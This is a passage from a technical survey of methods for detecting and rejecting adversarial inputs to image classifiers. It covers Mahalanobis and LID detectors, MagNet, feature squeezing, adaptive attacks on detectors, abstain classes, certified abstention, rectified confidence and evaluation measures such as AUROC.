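They tested both additions by showing photographs of house numbers to a network trained on CIFAR-10, with each method's threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures. A threshold on ordinary confidence rejected 32.5% of the house numbers, and one on the basic Mahalanobis score rejected 54.5%. The full method, with both additions, rejected 96.4%.

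For adversarial inputs, Lee and colleagues reported the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the detector ranks a random adversarial input as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50%. On a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, the full method reached 99.9% against the fast gradient sign method, 91.6% against DeepFool and 95.8% against Carlini and Wagner's attack.

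The detector's class averages and covariance come from clean pictures alone, but its layer weights come from a logistic regression trained on both clean and adversarial inputs. When the fast gradient sign method supplied all the adversarial training inputs, the AUROC fell to 78.1% against DeepFool but only to 93.9% against Carlini and Wagner's attack. All of these attacks targeted the classifier without taking the detector into account.

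### The dimension of the neighbourhood

Two points can have the same average distance to their neighbours but very different surroundings. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, therefore measured how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. This growth shows how many dimensions the data fill around a point, because doubling the radius multiplies the area of a circle by four and the volume of a sphere by eight.

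Ma and colleagues expected this number to be low for clean pictures, which should lie near a surface with relatively few dimensions. An attack can change every pixel value, so it is likely to push the picture off that surface into a region with many more dimensions. They estimate the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) from the distances to the k nearest clean training pictures:

LID(x) = −1 / [ (1/k) × sum over i of ln(r_i / r_k) ]

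Here r_i is the distance to the i-th nearest neighbour, and r_k is the distance to the farthest of the k neighbours. With k = 4, distances of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 give an estimate of 1.7, while distances of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 give 5.8. Most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface, so neighbours clustered near the maximum distance indicate a high dimension.

Searching the whole training set for neighbours would take a lot of computation, so Ma and colleagues compared each picture with a random sample of 100 clean ones, using the 20 nearest neighbours for CIFAR-10. They measured distances between activations at each of the network's 26 layers, which gave one estimate per layer. A logistic regression used these 26 estimates to calculate the probability that the picture was adversarial. The regression's training data also included pictures with random noise, labelled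 as harmless, to stop the detector from rejecting every noisy photograph.

On CIFAR-10, the local intrinsic dimensionality detector had an AUROC of 98.9% against Carlini and Wagner's attack but only 82.4% against the much simpler fast gradient method. When Lee and colleagues tested the same detector on a different network, its AUROC against Carlini and Wagner's attack was only 82.2%. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, found that the detector was ineffective on adversarial inputs made with another model. High local dimension therefore seems to be a property of particular combinations of attack and network rather than of adversarial inputs in general.

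### Comparing a picture with a changed copy

Most of the detectors described so far learn from adversarial inputs, so the defender has to guess which attacks will come. *MagNet* (2017) describes a system that learns only from clean pictures. It uses an autoencoder, a network that converts a picture into an internal representation and then tries to rebuild the picture from it. An autoencoder trained on clean photographs should rebuild similar photographs well and unfamiliar ones badly. The score is the reconstruction error:

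E(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖_p

Here ae(x) is the rebuilt picture, and p specifies the norm. The L2 norm gives more weight to large errors in a few places, while the L1 norm, the sum of all absolute errors, also reflects many small ones. *MagNet* recommends one detector for each norm. The threshold depends on the share of clean validation pictures that the operator is willing to reject.

A slight perturbation may barely change the reconstruction error, so another test compares the classifier's outputs for the image and its rebuilt copy. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ on a scale from 0 to 0.69. If the classifier gives the altered cat 99% for "dog" and 1% for "cat", and gives the rebuilt copy 10% and 90%, the divergence is 0.50. A clean photograph should score close to zero.

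The system in *MagNet* rejects a picture if its score on any test exceeds the threshold. It passes accepted pictures through an autoencoder before classifying them, to try to remove perturbations too small to detect. Unlike most separate detectors, it can therefore change the label of an accepted picture. *MagNet* acknowledges that the defence becomes less accurate when the attacker knows all its parameters, and proposes choosing an autoencoder at random from a large collection to make attacks harder.

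Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, replaced the trained autoencoder with simple image filters. One filter reduces the number of colour values. With 4 bits per channel instead of 8, each channel has 16 levels, spaced 17 apart on the scale from 0 to 255. If an attack changes a value from 100 to 108, both round to 102 and the change disappears. But a change from 105 to 113 becomes one from 102 to 119, which is more than twice as large. A poorly designed filter can therefore enlarge a perturbation, as the review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) points out. Other filters smooth the picture, for example by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours.

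The detector runs the classifier on the original picture and the filtered copy, and rejects the picture if the distance between the two sets of probabilities exceeds a threshold. Suppose the distance is the sum of the absolute differences. If filtering changes the probabilities for the altered cat picture from 99% "dog" and 1% "cat" to 20% and 80%, the distance is 1.58 out of a maximum of 2.

Different filters suit different attacks. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), another review, reducing the colour depth was especially effective against L2 and L-infinity attacks, which make small changes to many pixels. Smoothing was effective against L0 attacks, which make large changes to a few pixels. Xu and colleagues tested a combination of filters against eleven attacks, all designed without knowledge of the detector. The combination detected 98% of adversarial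 inputs on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, while rejecting about 5% of clean pictures.

A detector can also alter the network instead of the picture. Ma and colleagues tested an earlier detector that runs the classifier 50 times, each time with a random half of some activations switched off, and treats large variation in the output as suspicious. They trained it on examples made with the fast gradient method and tested it on a 50-step attack that continues after the label has changed. The AUROC was 2.65%, meaning the detector almost always rated adversarial inputs as less suspicious than clean ones. The attack had pushed the pictures so far into the wrong class that the output hardly varied between runs.

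The same problem could affect filters and autoencoders. They catch the altered cat image only if filtering or reconstructing it changes the "dog" label, and an attacker can look for a perturbation that keeps the wrong label after this processing.

### Training the detector against attacks on itself

Metzen and colleagues already considered an attacker who knows both networks. Their attack adjusts the picture to increase a weighted sum of two losses:

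(1 − σ) × L(classifier, correct label) + σ × L(detector, "adversarial")

The classifier's loss rises as it assigns a lower probability to the correct label, and the detector's loss rises as it assigns a lower probability to the picture being adversarial. The weight σ balances the attack's two aims of fooling the classifier and fooling the detector. With σ at 0.3 or 0.4, the attack reduced the accuracy of a conventionally trained detector to near chance, while the classifier's accuracy stayed below 30%.

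In response, Metzen and colleagues generated new attacks throughout training. They altered each picture in a batch with probability one half and drew σ at random, so that the detector trained against attackers with different priorities. Its accuracy stayed above 70% for every σ they tested. But the perturbation budget was only 1/255, an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget today.

Later work developed the idea with stronger attacks. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, adapted the minimax form of adversarial training to the detector:

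minimise over φ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ( L(f(x + δ), y) + L(g(x + δ), "adversarial") ) ]

Here f is the classifier, g is the detector and φ is the detector's parameters. The inner maximisation finds a perturbation that fools both networks, but the outer minimisation adjusts only the detector. Clean images have to remain in the training set, because a detector trained only on attacked images could do very well by labelling every image adversarial.

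Adding the two losses can produce a poor attack. A step that helps the image evade the detector may also restore the correct label, and the attack can alternate between the two aims without achieving both. Lapid and colleagues therefore used two attacks that Bryniarski and colleagues had published in 2021. Selective projected gradient descent works only on the aim it has not yet achieved. If the classifier already outputs "dog" but the detector still flags the image, the next step targets the detector alone.

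Orthogonal projected gradient descent tries to fool both the classifier and the detector, and it removes from each step toward one aim the part that would affect the other. Suppose a picture has two pixel values, the best direction for fooling the detector is (1, 1), and the classifier's loss changes only along (1, 0). The attack removes the (1, 0) part and moves along (0, 1). A small enough step changes the detector's output and leaves the classifier's loss almost unchanged.

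Lapid and colleagues trained six detector architectures in this way on CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet. They reported much better detection of adaptive attacks with no loss of accuracy on clean data. The classifier's accuracy could not fall because its parameters never changed. A detector can still make the system less useful by rejecting more clean images, so its false rejection rate matters as much as the classifier's accuracy.

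### A verifier that checks the label

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also train their verifier on attacks directed at it. The verifier is a complete second classifier, so it returns ten class probabilities instead of the probability that a picture is adversarial.

For each training picture x with correct label y, the method picks a wrong target label r. An attack then searches within the 8/255 budget for the altered picture u that minimises

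L(f(u), r) − L(g(u), y) + 0.05 × G(u, r)

Here f is the fixed classifier, g the verifier and L the cross-entropy loss. Suppose x shows a cat and r is "dog". The first term is small when the classifier gives "dog" a high probability, and the second is very negative when the verifier gives "cat" a low one. A candidate picture with 99% for "dog" from the classifier and 80% for "cat" from the verifier has a sum of −0.21. Another with 80% for "dog" and 5% for "cat" has a sum of −2.77. The attack selects the second picture because its sum is lower, and this picture misleads both networks.

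The remaining term, G, pushes the altered cat's activations inside the classifier towards those of a real dog. For every class, Vashagh and Razavi-Far select up to 256 activations that best distinguish genuine members of the class from adversarial inputs aimed at it. The class's signature consists of the typical value and spread of each of these activations on clean pictures. G is high when the altered picture's activations lie unusually far from the dog signature, or when they are not clearly closer to it than to any other class's signature. In their experiments, the signatures made the verifier more accurate on clean pictures but worse at detecting attacks.

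The verifier then learns to label both the clean and the altered picture correctly:

loss = L(g(x), y) + 1.5 × L(g(u), y) + 0.5 × D(f(x), g(x))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two networks' probabilities on the clean picture. It penalises the verifier for differing from the classifier on ordinary inputs, where disagreement would cause false rejections.

When the system is in use, it no longer needs the signatures. The classifier labels the picture, and the verifier supplies the score:

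A(x) = 1 − (the verifier's probability for the classifier's label)

If the classifier labels the altered cat "dog" and the verifier gives "dog" a probability of 3%, the score is 0.97. The system compares this score with a threshold for "dog". Vashagh and Razavi-Far set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores for clean pictures that the classifier labels "dog" and that neither network was trained on. About 5% of clean pictures with each label will then score above the threshold for that label. A single threshold for all ten classes could reject many cats and hardly any trucks if the verifier were generally less confident about cats.

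The rule differs from checking whether the two networks agree. Suppose the threshold for "dog" is 0.60. If the verifier gives "dog" 35% and no other class more than 25%, both networks choose "dog", but the score is 0.65 and the system rejects the picture. If the verifier gives "cat" 45% and "dog" 42%, the networks disagree, but the score is 0.58 and the picture passes.

The training attack doesn't match this rule exactly. It tries to move the verifier away from the correct label, "cat", whereas an attacker has to make the verifier support "dog". If the verifier gives 90% for "truck", the attack counts as a success during training, even though the system would reject the picture. The training attack therefore only indirectly covers attacks that directly raise the verifier's probability for "dog".

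The verifier is in effect an adversarially trained classifier, so this separate detector still relies on a confidence score. CCAT aims for a low probability on every label, whereas the verifier trains on the correct label. If the classifier labels an adversarial picture of a cat "dog", the verifier should give "cat" a high score and "dog" a low one. Having two networks also lets the system keep the ordinary classifier's labels, which were right for 93.4% of a set of clean CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 85.7% for the verifier's.

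### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and a written question and answers in words. It has no fixed list of ten labels, so a detector cannot look up the probability of "dog" in the same way. A detector could still use some of the other signals. A second network could take as input the activations from the part of the model that processes the picture, and an engineer could compare the answers to the original picture and a smoothed copy. But two answers can use different words and mean the same thing, so the comparison needs a measure of meaning. Detection is simpler for models such as CLIP, which score how well a picture matches each of several captions. A softmax turns those scores into probabilities, to which the engineer can apply a confidence threshold.

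### Tests on a batch of inputs

Some statistical tests judge a sequence of inputs together. *Detect Adversarial Examples with Exchangeability Martingale* (Dong, Bresson and Boström, 2025) describes one. A sequence is exchangeable if every order of its members is equally likely, as with clean pictures drawn independently from one source. An exchangeability martingale can be understood as a running bet that the sequence is not exchangeable.

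Each new picture first gets a p-value, which is the share of pictures so far, including the new one, that look at least as suspicious. For clean pictures, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The bettor starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it after every picture by a factor that is large for small p-values. One such factor, 0.5 / √p, averages 1 for clean pictures, so the bettor has no advantage on them and the capital has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. A picture with a p-value of 0.04 multiplies the capital by 2.5, and six in a row raise it from 1 to 244. One clean picture in 25 looks this suspicious, but a run of six is strong evidence that the source has changed.

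The alarm does not show which pictures are adversarial, so an operator who rejected a whole batch of 100 because one was adversarial would also reject 99 clean pictures. An alarm does not even show that any picture is adversarial, because a new camera or a change in the weather can also make a sequence stop being exchangeable. The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that any one picture is clean. After 1,000 clean pictures, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001, which multiplies the capital by 16, so a single adversarial input after a long clean sequence is unlikely to trigger an alarm set at 100, however strange the input looks.

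## Abstain classes and paired scores: rejection learned together with the labels

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, also began with a batch test. About 50 adversarial inputs were usually enough to show that the batch came from a different distribution than the training data. To reject individual pictures, they added an output for adversarial inputs to the classifier. Later papers call such an output an abstain class.

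### An extra class for adversarial inputs

With an abstain class, a CIFAR-10 network has eleven outputs instead of ten. Grosse and colleagues trained an ordinary network and attacked it to produce adversarial versions of its training data. They then trained a new network on batches that were two thirds clean inputs with their normal labels and one third adversarial inputs labelled as the abstain class. The system rejects an input when the abstain class has the highest probability, so nobody has to choose a threshold.

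CCAT trains the network towards equal probabilities, whereas the target here is 100% for the abstain class. If the network gave each of its eleven classes 9.1%, it would be as unconfident as possible, but its loss would still be 2.4. The loss reaches zero only if the abstain class gets 100%, so the network has to find something in the picture that marks it as adversarial. If it gives an altered picture of a cat 40% for "dog", 35% for "cat" and 25% for the abstain class, the system labels the picture a dog, but a confidence threshold of 90% would reject it.

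On MNIST, the method worked well against the attack used in training. When Grosse and colleagues ran new attacks on the trained network, it rejected 99.9% of digits altered by the fast gradient sign method. It rejected 83.8% of those altered by a saliency-map attack, which changes a few well-chosen pixels, and mislabelled the other 16.2%. Accuracy on clean digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%, and the network rejected about 0.5% of them.

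The defence could fail against an attack that was not used in training. A network trained only on the fast gradient sign method mislabelled 90.4% of digits altered by the saliency-map attack. Training on the saliency-map attack transferred much better, with an error rate of about 3% against fast-gradient changes of 0.275. On a dataset of Android malware, the extra class gave almost no protection against the fast gradient sign method, which still succeeded 92% of the time.

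The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) objects that the networks were small, the datasets had few classes, and the defender needs examples of an attack before training against it. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that stronger, optimisation-based attacks defeat the method, as Carlini and Wagner had found.

### A loss that accepts two answers

Training every altered picture towards the abstain class also penalises a network that would have labelled some of them correctly. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, removed this penalty. Their method, Combined Abstention Robustness Learning (CARL), accepts either the correct label or rejection for an altered picture, but requires the correct label for a clean one. They tried two losses for altered pictures:

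loss 1 = −ln(p_y + p_a)

loss 2 = (−ln p_y) × (−ln p_a)

Here p_y is the probability of the correct class and p_a that of the abstain class. Both losses approach zero when either probability approaches 100%. They compare as follows for an altered cat:

| "Cat" | Abstain | "Dog" | Decision | Loss 1 | Loss 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 5% | Reject | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| 59% | 1% | 40% | "Cat" | 0.51 | 2.43 |
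| 30% | 30% | 40% | "Dog" | 0.51 | 1.45 |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 99% | "Dog" | 4.61 | 28.1 |

Neither loss matches the decision rule exactly. Loss 1 is the same for the second and third outputs, although only the third produces a wrong label. Loss 2 is higher for the correct "cat" than for the unconfident "dog". Laidlaw and Feizi found no significant difference in error rates between classifiers trained with the two losses.

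Training adds the chosen loss, multiplied by a weight λ, to the ordinary loss on the clean picture. Another term penalises the network when the gap between the correct logit and the largest other logit changes sharply with the input. A larger λ makes the network reject more clean pictures.

The training attack has to overcome both acceptable answers. One version raises

(highest logit among the wrong classes) − max(z_y, z_a)

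where z_y and z_a are the logits of the correct class and the abstain class. With logits of 2 for "cat", 5 for abstain and 4 for "dog", the value is −1 and the attack has failed, even though "dog" already beats "cat". Laidlaw and Feizi noticed that the attack sometimes stepped over a narrow "dog" region between the "cat" and abstain regions, so they reduced the step size as the attack proceeded. A network trained against one version of the attack tended to be weak against another, so they picked a version at random during training.

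The comparison baseline was an adversarially trained classifier that rejected any picture whose label an attack could change within a distance γ. Suppose γ equals the attacker's budget and an attack turns a correctly labelled cat into a "dog". The original picture lies within γ of the altered one and has a different label, so a perfect search would find it and reject the "dog". With such a search, the system would accept errors only on pictures that the classifier mislabels even without an attack. But the system has to run an attack on every input, and it rejects many clean pictures near a class boundary.

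Laidlaw and Feizi tested both methods on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The last column gives the share of images for which an attack caused a wrong label that the model did not reject.

| Method | Clean: correct | Clean: rejected | Clean: wrong | Under attack: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, γ = 0 | 77.1% | 0.0% | 22.9% | 50.9% |
| Margin, γ = 4/255 | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% |
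| Margin, γ = 8/255 | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 11.7% |
| CARL, loss 1, λ = 1 | 68.1% | 30.0% | 1.8% | 35.8% |
| CARL, loss 1, λ = 4 | 54.3% | 45.3% | 0.4% | 13.9% |

At a false rejection rate of about 30%, CARL labels more clean pictures correctly than the margin method but makes more errors under attack. If we join the margin method's results with straight lines, CARL's error under attack is about 1 point lower at λ = 1 and 4 points lower at λ = 4 for the same clean accuracy. This gain is small, though CARL faced six attacks and the margin method only one. CARL's clearer advantage is speed, because it needs no attack at run time. Both methods have high rejection rates, which would make them hard to use where a person has to review every rejected picture.

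With λ = 1, CARL also rejected every image of pure noise, although it had not trained on noise. With loss 1 and λ = 1/2, it rejected none, so this behaviour depends on how strongly training favours caution.

### A certificate for the correct label or rejection

Six attacks can miss a perturbation that a seventh would find. Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, therefore trained a network with an abstain class for which a computer can prove the absence of accepted errors. Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, restate the condition for one picture:

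for every wrong class k: min over permitted changes of max(z_y − z_k, z_a − z_k) ≥ 0

If the minimum is above zero for every k, no change within the budget can make the model output a wrong class. The attacker may still be able to force a rejection, so the certificate does not guarantee a correct label. It applies only to the picture and budget checked.

Finding the exact minimum takes too long for a large network, so the method uses interval bound propagation. It starts with the range of values that the attacker can give each pixel, then calculates a range for each activation, layer by layer. If an activation equals 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, it must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The calculation does not account for the possibility that a and b cannot reach their extremes together. The ranges therefore always contain the true values but are often too wide, and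 they tend to widen with each layer.

The proof must also combine the two acceptable answers. Suppose the last hidden layer has one activation h, which the attacker can move anywhere between 0 and 2, and the logits satisfy

z_cat − z_dog = 1 − h

z_abstain − z_dog = h − 0.5

At h = 2, "dog" beats "cat", and at h = 0 it beats the abstain class, so neither "cat" nor abstain beats "dog" for every h. But if we subtract the "dog" score from each of the other two scores, the average of the two differences is 0.25 for every h. The larger of two numbers is never below their average, so either "cat" or abstain always beats "dog". In general, the verifier looks for non-negative weights, adding up to 1, that keep the weighted average of the differences at or above zero across the whole range. If it finds none, the picture remains unverified, but there may still be no attack.

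Training combines a worst-case loss for the correct label, the ordinary loss on clean pictures and a worst-case loss that allows rejection:

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of min(−ln p_y, −ln p_a)

Training minimises upper bounds on the worst-case losses, obtained from the intervals, whereas CARL's attacks may underestimate them.

### Several abstain classes

One abstain class may be too simple to cover all the ways a picture can change. Baharlouei and colleagues illustrate this with inputs on a line. Clean inputs cluster around 0 and adversarial ones around −10 and 10, with twice as many adversarial inputs as clean ones. A linear abstain class can reject everything above 5 or everything below −5, but not both, so it misses half of the adversarial inputs and has an error rate of about 34%. Two abstain classes can cover both sides and reduce the error rate to about 0.5%.

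Training may fail to find that solution. If both abstain classes begin by rejecting large values, a small adjustment to either still won't make it reject the cluster at −10. Moving their shared cut-off away from 5 only increases the errors around it. Training then stops at a local minimum where both classes reject the same values. Baharlouei and colleagues call this model degeneracy.

To keep every abstain class in use, training adds a penalty whenever a class's average weight over a batch falls below a chosen floor. These weights come from the verifier and show how much each abstain class contributes to the proofs. In a small CIFAR-10 network without the penalty, four abstain classes worked best and ten did worse than one. With the penalty, performance was nearly constant from four classes to ten.

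An extra layer could merge several abstain classes into one by taking their highest logit. That network would make the same decisions, but the extra layer would widen the intervals and make fewer pictures provable.

Baharlouei and colleagues also tested larger CIFAR-10 networks. In their results, clean error includes rejected clean pictures, and verified error is the share of pictures without a certificate. Beta-CROWN is a slower verifier that gets tighter bounds by splitting the ranges of some activations and checking each part.

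| Network and verifier | Clean error, 8/255 | Verified error, 8/255 | Clean error, 16/255 | Verified error, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstain class, intervals | 50.51% | 68.44% | 68.97% | 78.12% |
| One abstain class, intervals | 55.60% | 63.63% | 66.37% | 67.92% |
| Several, intervals | 56.72% | 61.45% | 66.25% | 64.57% |
| Several, beta-CROWN | 56.72% | 57.55% | 66.25% | 62.81% |

At 8/255, the first abstain class lowers verified error by 4.8 points but raises clean error by 5.1. At 16/255, it lowers both. With the same verifier, adding more abstain classes lowers verified error by another 2.2 points at 8/255 and 3.4 at 16/255. Baharlouei and colleagues report a gain of more than 5 points on CIFAR-10, but part of the gain in these networks comes from switching the verifier to beta-CROWN, which accounts for 3.9 of the 6.1 points at 8/255.

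At 16/255, the networks with several abstain classes have a lower verified error than clean error. This is possible because a clean picture that the network rejects counts as a clean error but can still receive a certificate. With beta-CROWN, 37.19% of pictures have a certificate, but the network labels only 33.75% of clean pictures correctly. At least 3.4% of the test set must therefore be certified pictures that the network rejects even when they are unaltered. These pictures would fail Tramèr's stricter test, which requires the correct label for the original.

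The published figures at 8/255 also call for some caution. Baharlouei and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper that PGD succeeded on 60.29% of images, more than the 57.55% that beta-CROWN could not certify. An attack's success rate cannot exceed the verified error of the same network if both figures count errors in the same way. The clean errors differ slightly, at 56.44% and 56.72%, so the figures may describe different networks or use different definitions of success.

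### Reverse cross-entropy and feature density

Another way to combine the designs is to train the classifier so that a separate detector works better on its features. Pang, Du and colleagues proposed this in *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2018), which Laidlaw and Feizi describe as combining an alternative training loss with density estimation. The loss, reverse cross-entropy, trains the network to give the correct class the lowest probability. With ten classes, the target for a cat photograph is 0% for "cat" and 11.1% for each of the others. Reversing the sign of every logit afterwards makes "cat" the most probable class.

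If the trained network gives "cat" a logit of −3 and every other class 2, reversing their signs gives 3 and −2, and softmax then gives "cat" 94.3% and each other class 0.6%. Ordinary cross-entropy favours a high probability for "cat" but doesn't directly control how the rest is split among the other classes. Reverse cross-entropy also pushes the wrong classes towards equal probabilities, which should place the features of clean cat images in a narrower region.

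The detector measures how densely training pictures with the predicted label surround the new picture in that feature space:

density(x) = average over training pictures i with that label of exp(−‖f(x) − f(x_i)‖² / σ²)

The constant σ sets how quickly a neighbour's contribution falls with distance. With σ = 1, a training picture at a distance of 0.5 contributes 0.78 and one at a distance of 2 contributes 0.02. The system rejects pictures with low density. An altered picture of a cat that is only just classified as "dog" may keep an unusually high probability for "cat", which would place it outside the dense region of genuine dogs. An attacker who knows the detector can try to move the picture into that region, so the training makes evasion harder only if doing so requires a larger perturbation.

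### Confidence and true confidence

Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, kept the ordinary classes and learned a correction to the confidence. They started from true confidence, their term for the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. If the network assigns 80% to "dog" and 15% to "cat" for an altered image of a cat, its confidence is 80% and its true confidence is 15%.

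When a classifier's confidence in its predicted label exceeds 50%, its true confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to the correct label, shows whether the prediction is right. If the prediction is right, the two values are equal, so true confidence also exceeds 50%. If it is wrong, the correct label has at most the remaining probability, so true confidence is below 50%. But a deployed system cannot calculate true confidence because it does not know the correct label.

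Pang and colleagues therefore added a small network that uses the classifier's last features to compute a rectifier A(x) between 0 and 1. It gives

rectified confidence = confidence × A(x)

Training adjusts A(x) so that the product of A(x) and confidence approaches true confidence. The ideal value, A*, is true confidence divided by confidence. It is 1 for a correct label and 0.15 / 0.80 = 0.19 for the altered cat. If the trained rectifier gives 0.30 for the cat instead, the rectified confidence is 0.30 × 0.80 = 24%, which is still well below 50%.

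Pang and colleagues prove how much error the rectifier can have while still separating correct labels from wrong ones. Suppose A(x) differs from A* by at most ξ/2, for some ξ between 0 and 1. If the system first rejects every picture with confidence of 1/(2 − ξ) or less, then every remaining correct label has a rectified confidence above 50% and every remaining wrong label has one below 50%. They also prove this for a bound on the ratio of A(x) to A*.

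The proof takes two steps. Let c be the confidence, so that c(2 − ξ) is greater than 1. For a correct label, A(x) is at least 1 − ξ/2, and

rectified confidence ≥ c(1 − ξ/2) > 1/2

For a wrong label, true confidence is at most 1 − c, and the rectifier's error can add at most cξ/2, so

rectified confidence ≤ 1 − c + cξ/2 = 1 − c(1 − ξ/2) < 1/2

### How often the condition holds

Raising ξ from 0.1 to 0.8 increases the rectifier's allowed error from 0.05 to 0.4, but it also raises the confidence threshold from 52.6% to 83.3%. A rectifier that always gives 0.5 is off by at most 0.5, which corresponds to ξ = 1 and a threshold of 100%, so the system would reject everything.

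When the classifier is 99% confident, the rectifier can be less precise, because A(x) only has to be above about 0.505 for a correct label and below it for a wrong one. But the theorem still assumes that the rectifier can tell right labels from wrong ones on those pictures, which is the detector's whole task. An attacker can search for a picture where the rectifier fails, and the theorem does not limit how many such pictures exist.

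An operator cannot check the condition on a new picture either, because A* depends on the correct label. Pang and colleagues estimate that 70% to 90% of CIFAR test pictures might satisfy it with ξ = 0.1. They inferred this range, without measuring it, by comparing learning the rectifier to a classification problem with 20 classes and placing its accuracy between typical results for 10 and 100 classes. The estimate concerns individual test pictures. They compare covering every perturbation within a budget to training a certified classifier, which is much harder.

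Their experiments suggest that the learned score achieves little of the improvement possible with true confidence. They attacked adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with ten PGD steps and set each threshold to accept 95% of correctly labelled inputs. When they rejected inputs by confidence, 57.2% of the accepted labels were correct. Rectified confidence raised this to 58.4%, and true confidence, which is calculated with the correct labels, would have raised it to 88.8%. The 58.4% result used rectified confidence alone, so it does not directly test the two-threshold rule.

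Pang and colleagues also searched for the smallest L-infinity change that would fool the classifier and keep rectified confidence above the median for the training set. That change was 2.6 times as large as the one needed to fool the classifier alone. An existing detector based on an energy score, calculated from all the logits, increased the required change by the same factor. Most of the extra protection in this test therefore seems to come from making the attacker satisfy a second condition, rather than from pairing confidence with its rectified version.

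## Measures for a classifier that may reject

A single accuracy figure can describe how well a classifier that always gives a label does on a set of pictures, but it can mislead if the classifier may also reject inputs. For example, if two systems each receive 100 altered photographs of cats, the first might label 50 correctly and 50 wrongly, while the second labels 5 correctly and 5 wrongly and rejects the other 90. Accuracy over all 100 photographs is 50% for the first system and 5% for the second. Accuracy over the accepted photographs alone is 50% for both. Neither measure shows that the second system gives only a tenth as many wrong labels.

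These counts also leave out what each system does with ordinary photographs. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advise anyone testing a defence that rejects inputs to measure its effect on clean pictures and plot how that effect changes with the threshold. They note that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable if attacks are very unlikely and errors under attack do little harm. Some systems are allowed to reject adversarial inputs but must still label pictures with ordinary noise.

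Papers on the two designs measure these effects differently. Lee et al. and Ma et al. reported the area under the ROC curve for their detectors, while Stutz et al. fixed one threshold for CCAT and reported an error rate. Converting one figure into the other requires the underlying scores.

### The area under the ROC curve

Each threshold gives a false rejection rate on clean pictures and a missed attack rate on adversarial ones. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of adversarial pictures rejected against the share of clean pictures rejected, at every threshold. The area under the curve doesn't depend on any one threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing scores with different scales. But it gives weight to thresholds that reject half of all clean pictures, which few operators would accept.

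Two detectors can have the same area under the ROC curve but miss very different shares of attacks. For example, one hypothetical detector scores 90% of adversarial inputs as more suspicious than any clean picture, and the other 10% as less suspicious than any clean picture. A second scores every adversarial input as more suspicious than 90% of clean pictures but less suspicious than the remaining 10%. Both have an area of 90%. If the operator rejects 1% of clean pictures, the first detector misses 10% of attacks and the second misses all of them.

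Stutz and colleagues left the area out of their main results for this reason. Their supplementary results on SVHN, the dataset of house numbers, include it:

| Network | ROC area | Error under attack, with threshold | Error under attack, no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Adversarial training | 55% | 54.9% | 56.9% |
| CCAT, ρ = 1 | 74% | 43.0% | 82.4% |
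| CCAT, ρ = 6 | 64% | 32.8% | 72.1% |
| CCAT, ρ = 10 | 67% | 38.5% | 91.0% |

CCAT with ρ = 1 is the best network by area, CCAT with ρ = 6 is the best by error with the threshold, and the adversarially trained network is the best by error without a threshold. The ordinary network's area of 17% means that it usually gave a successful adversarial input higher confidence than a clean picture.

### One fixed threshold

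Stutz and colleagues choose a threshold that rejects at most 1% of correctly labelled clean pictures, which they find by sorting the confidences of such pictures in a held-out set of 1,000. This requires no adversarial inputs, so the threshold doesn't depend on the choice of attack, and the same rule works for any classifier or detector. However, a CIFAR-10 network with 90% accuracy labels about 900 of the 1,000 correctly, so the threshold depends on only the nine or so of these with the lowest confidence.

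The 1% limit on rejections covers only pictures that the classifier labels correctly. On SVHN, CCAT mislabelled 2.9% of all clean pictures, but only 2.1% of those it accepted. These rates imply that, out of 1,000 clean pictures, the threshold rejected about 10 of the 971 with correct labels and 8 of the 29 with wrong ones. Rejecting mislabelled pictures is useful, but it increases the number the fallback has to handle from about 10 to about 18.

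*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) reports the attack's success rate when the detector rejects 5% of clean inputs, written SR@5, and when it rejects 50%. The 50% setting is deliberately extreme, since it would halve the model's accuracy. An attack counts as successful only if the system accepts the picture with the particular wrong label that the attacker chose. If the attacker wanted "dog" and the system accepted "truck", the result would not count, although it is a missed attack by the broader definition. An SR@5 of 94% could mean that every picture received the chosen label and the detector caught 6% of them, or that 94% received it and the detector caught none of those.

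### Which inputs are the positives

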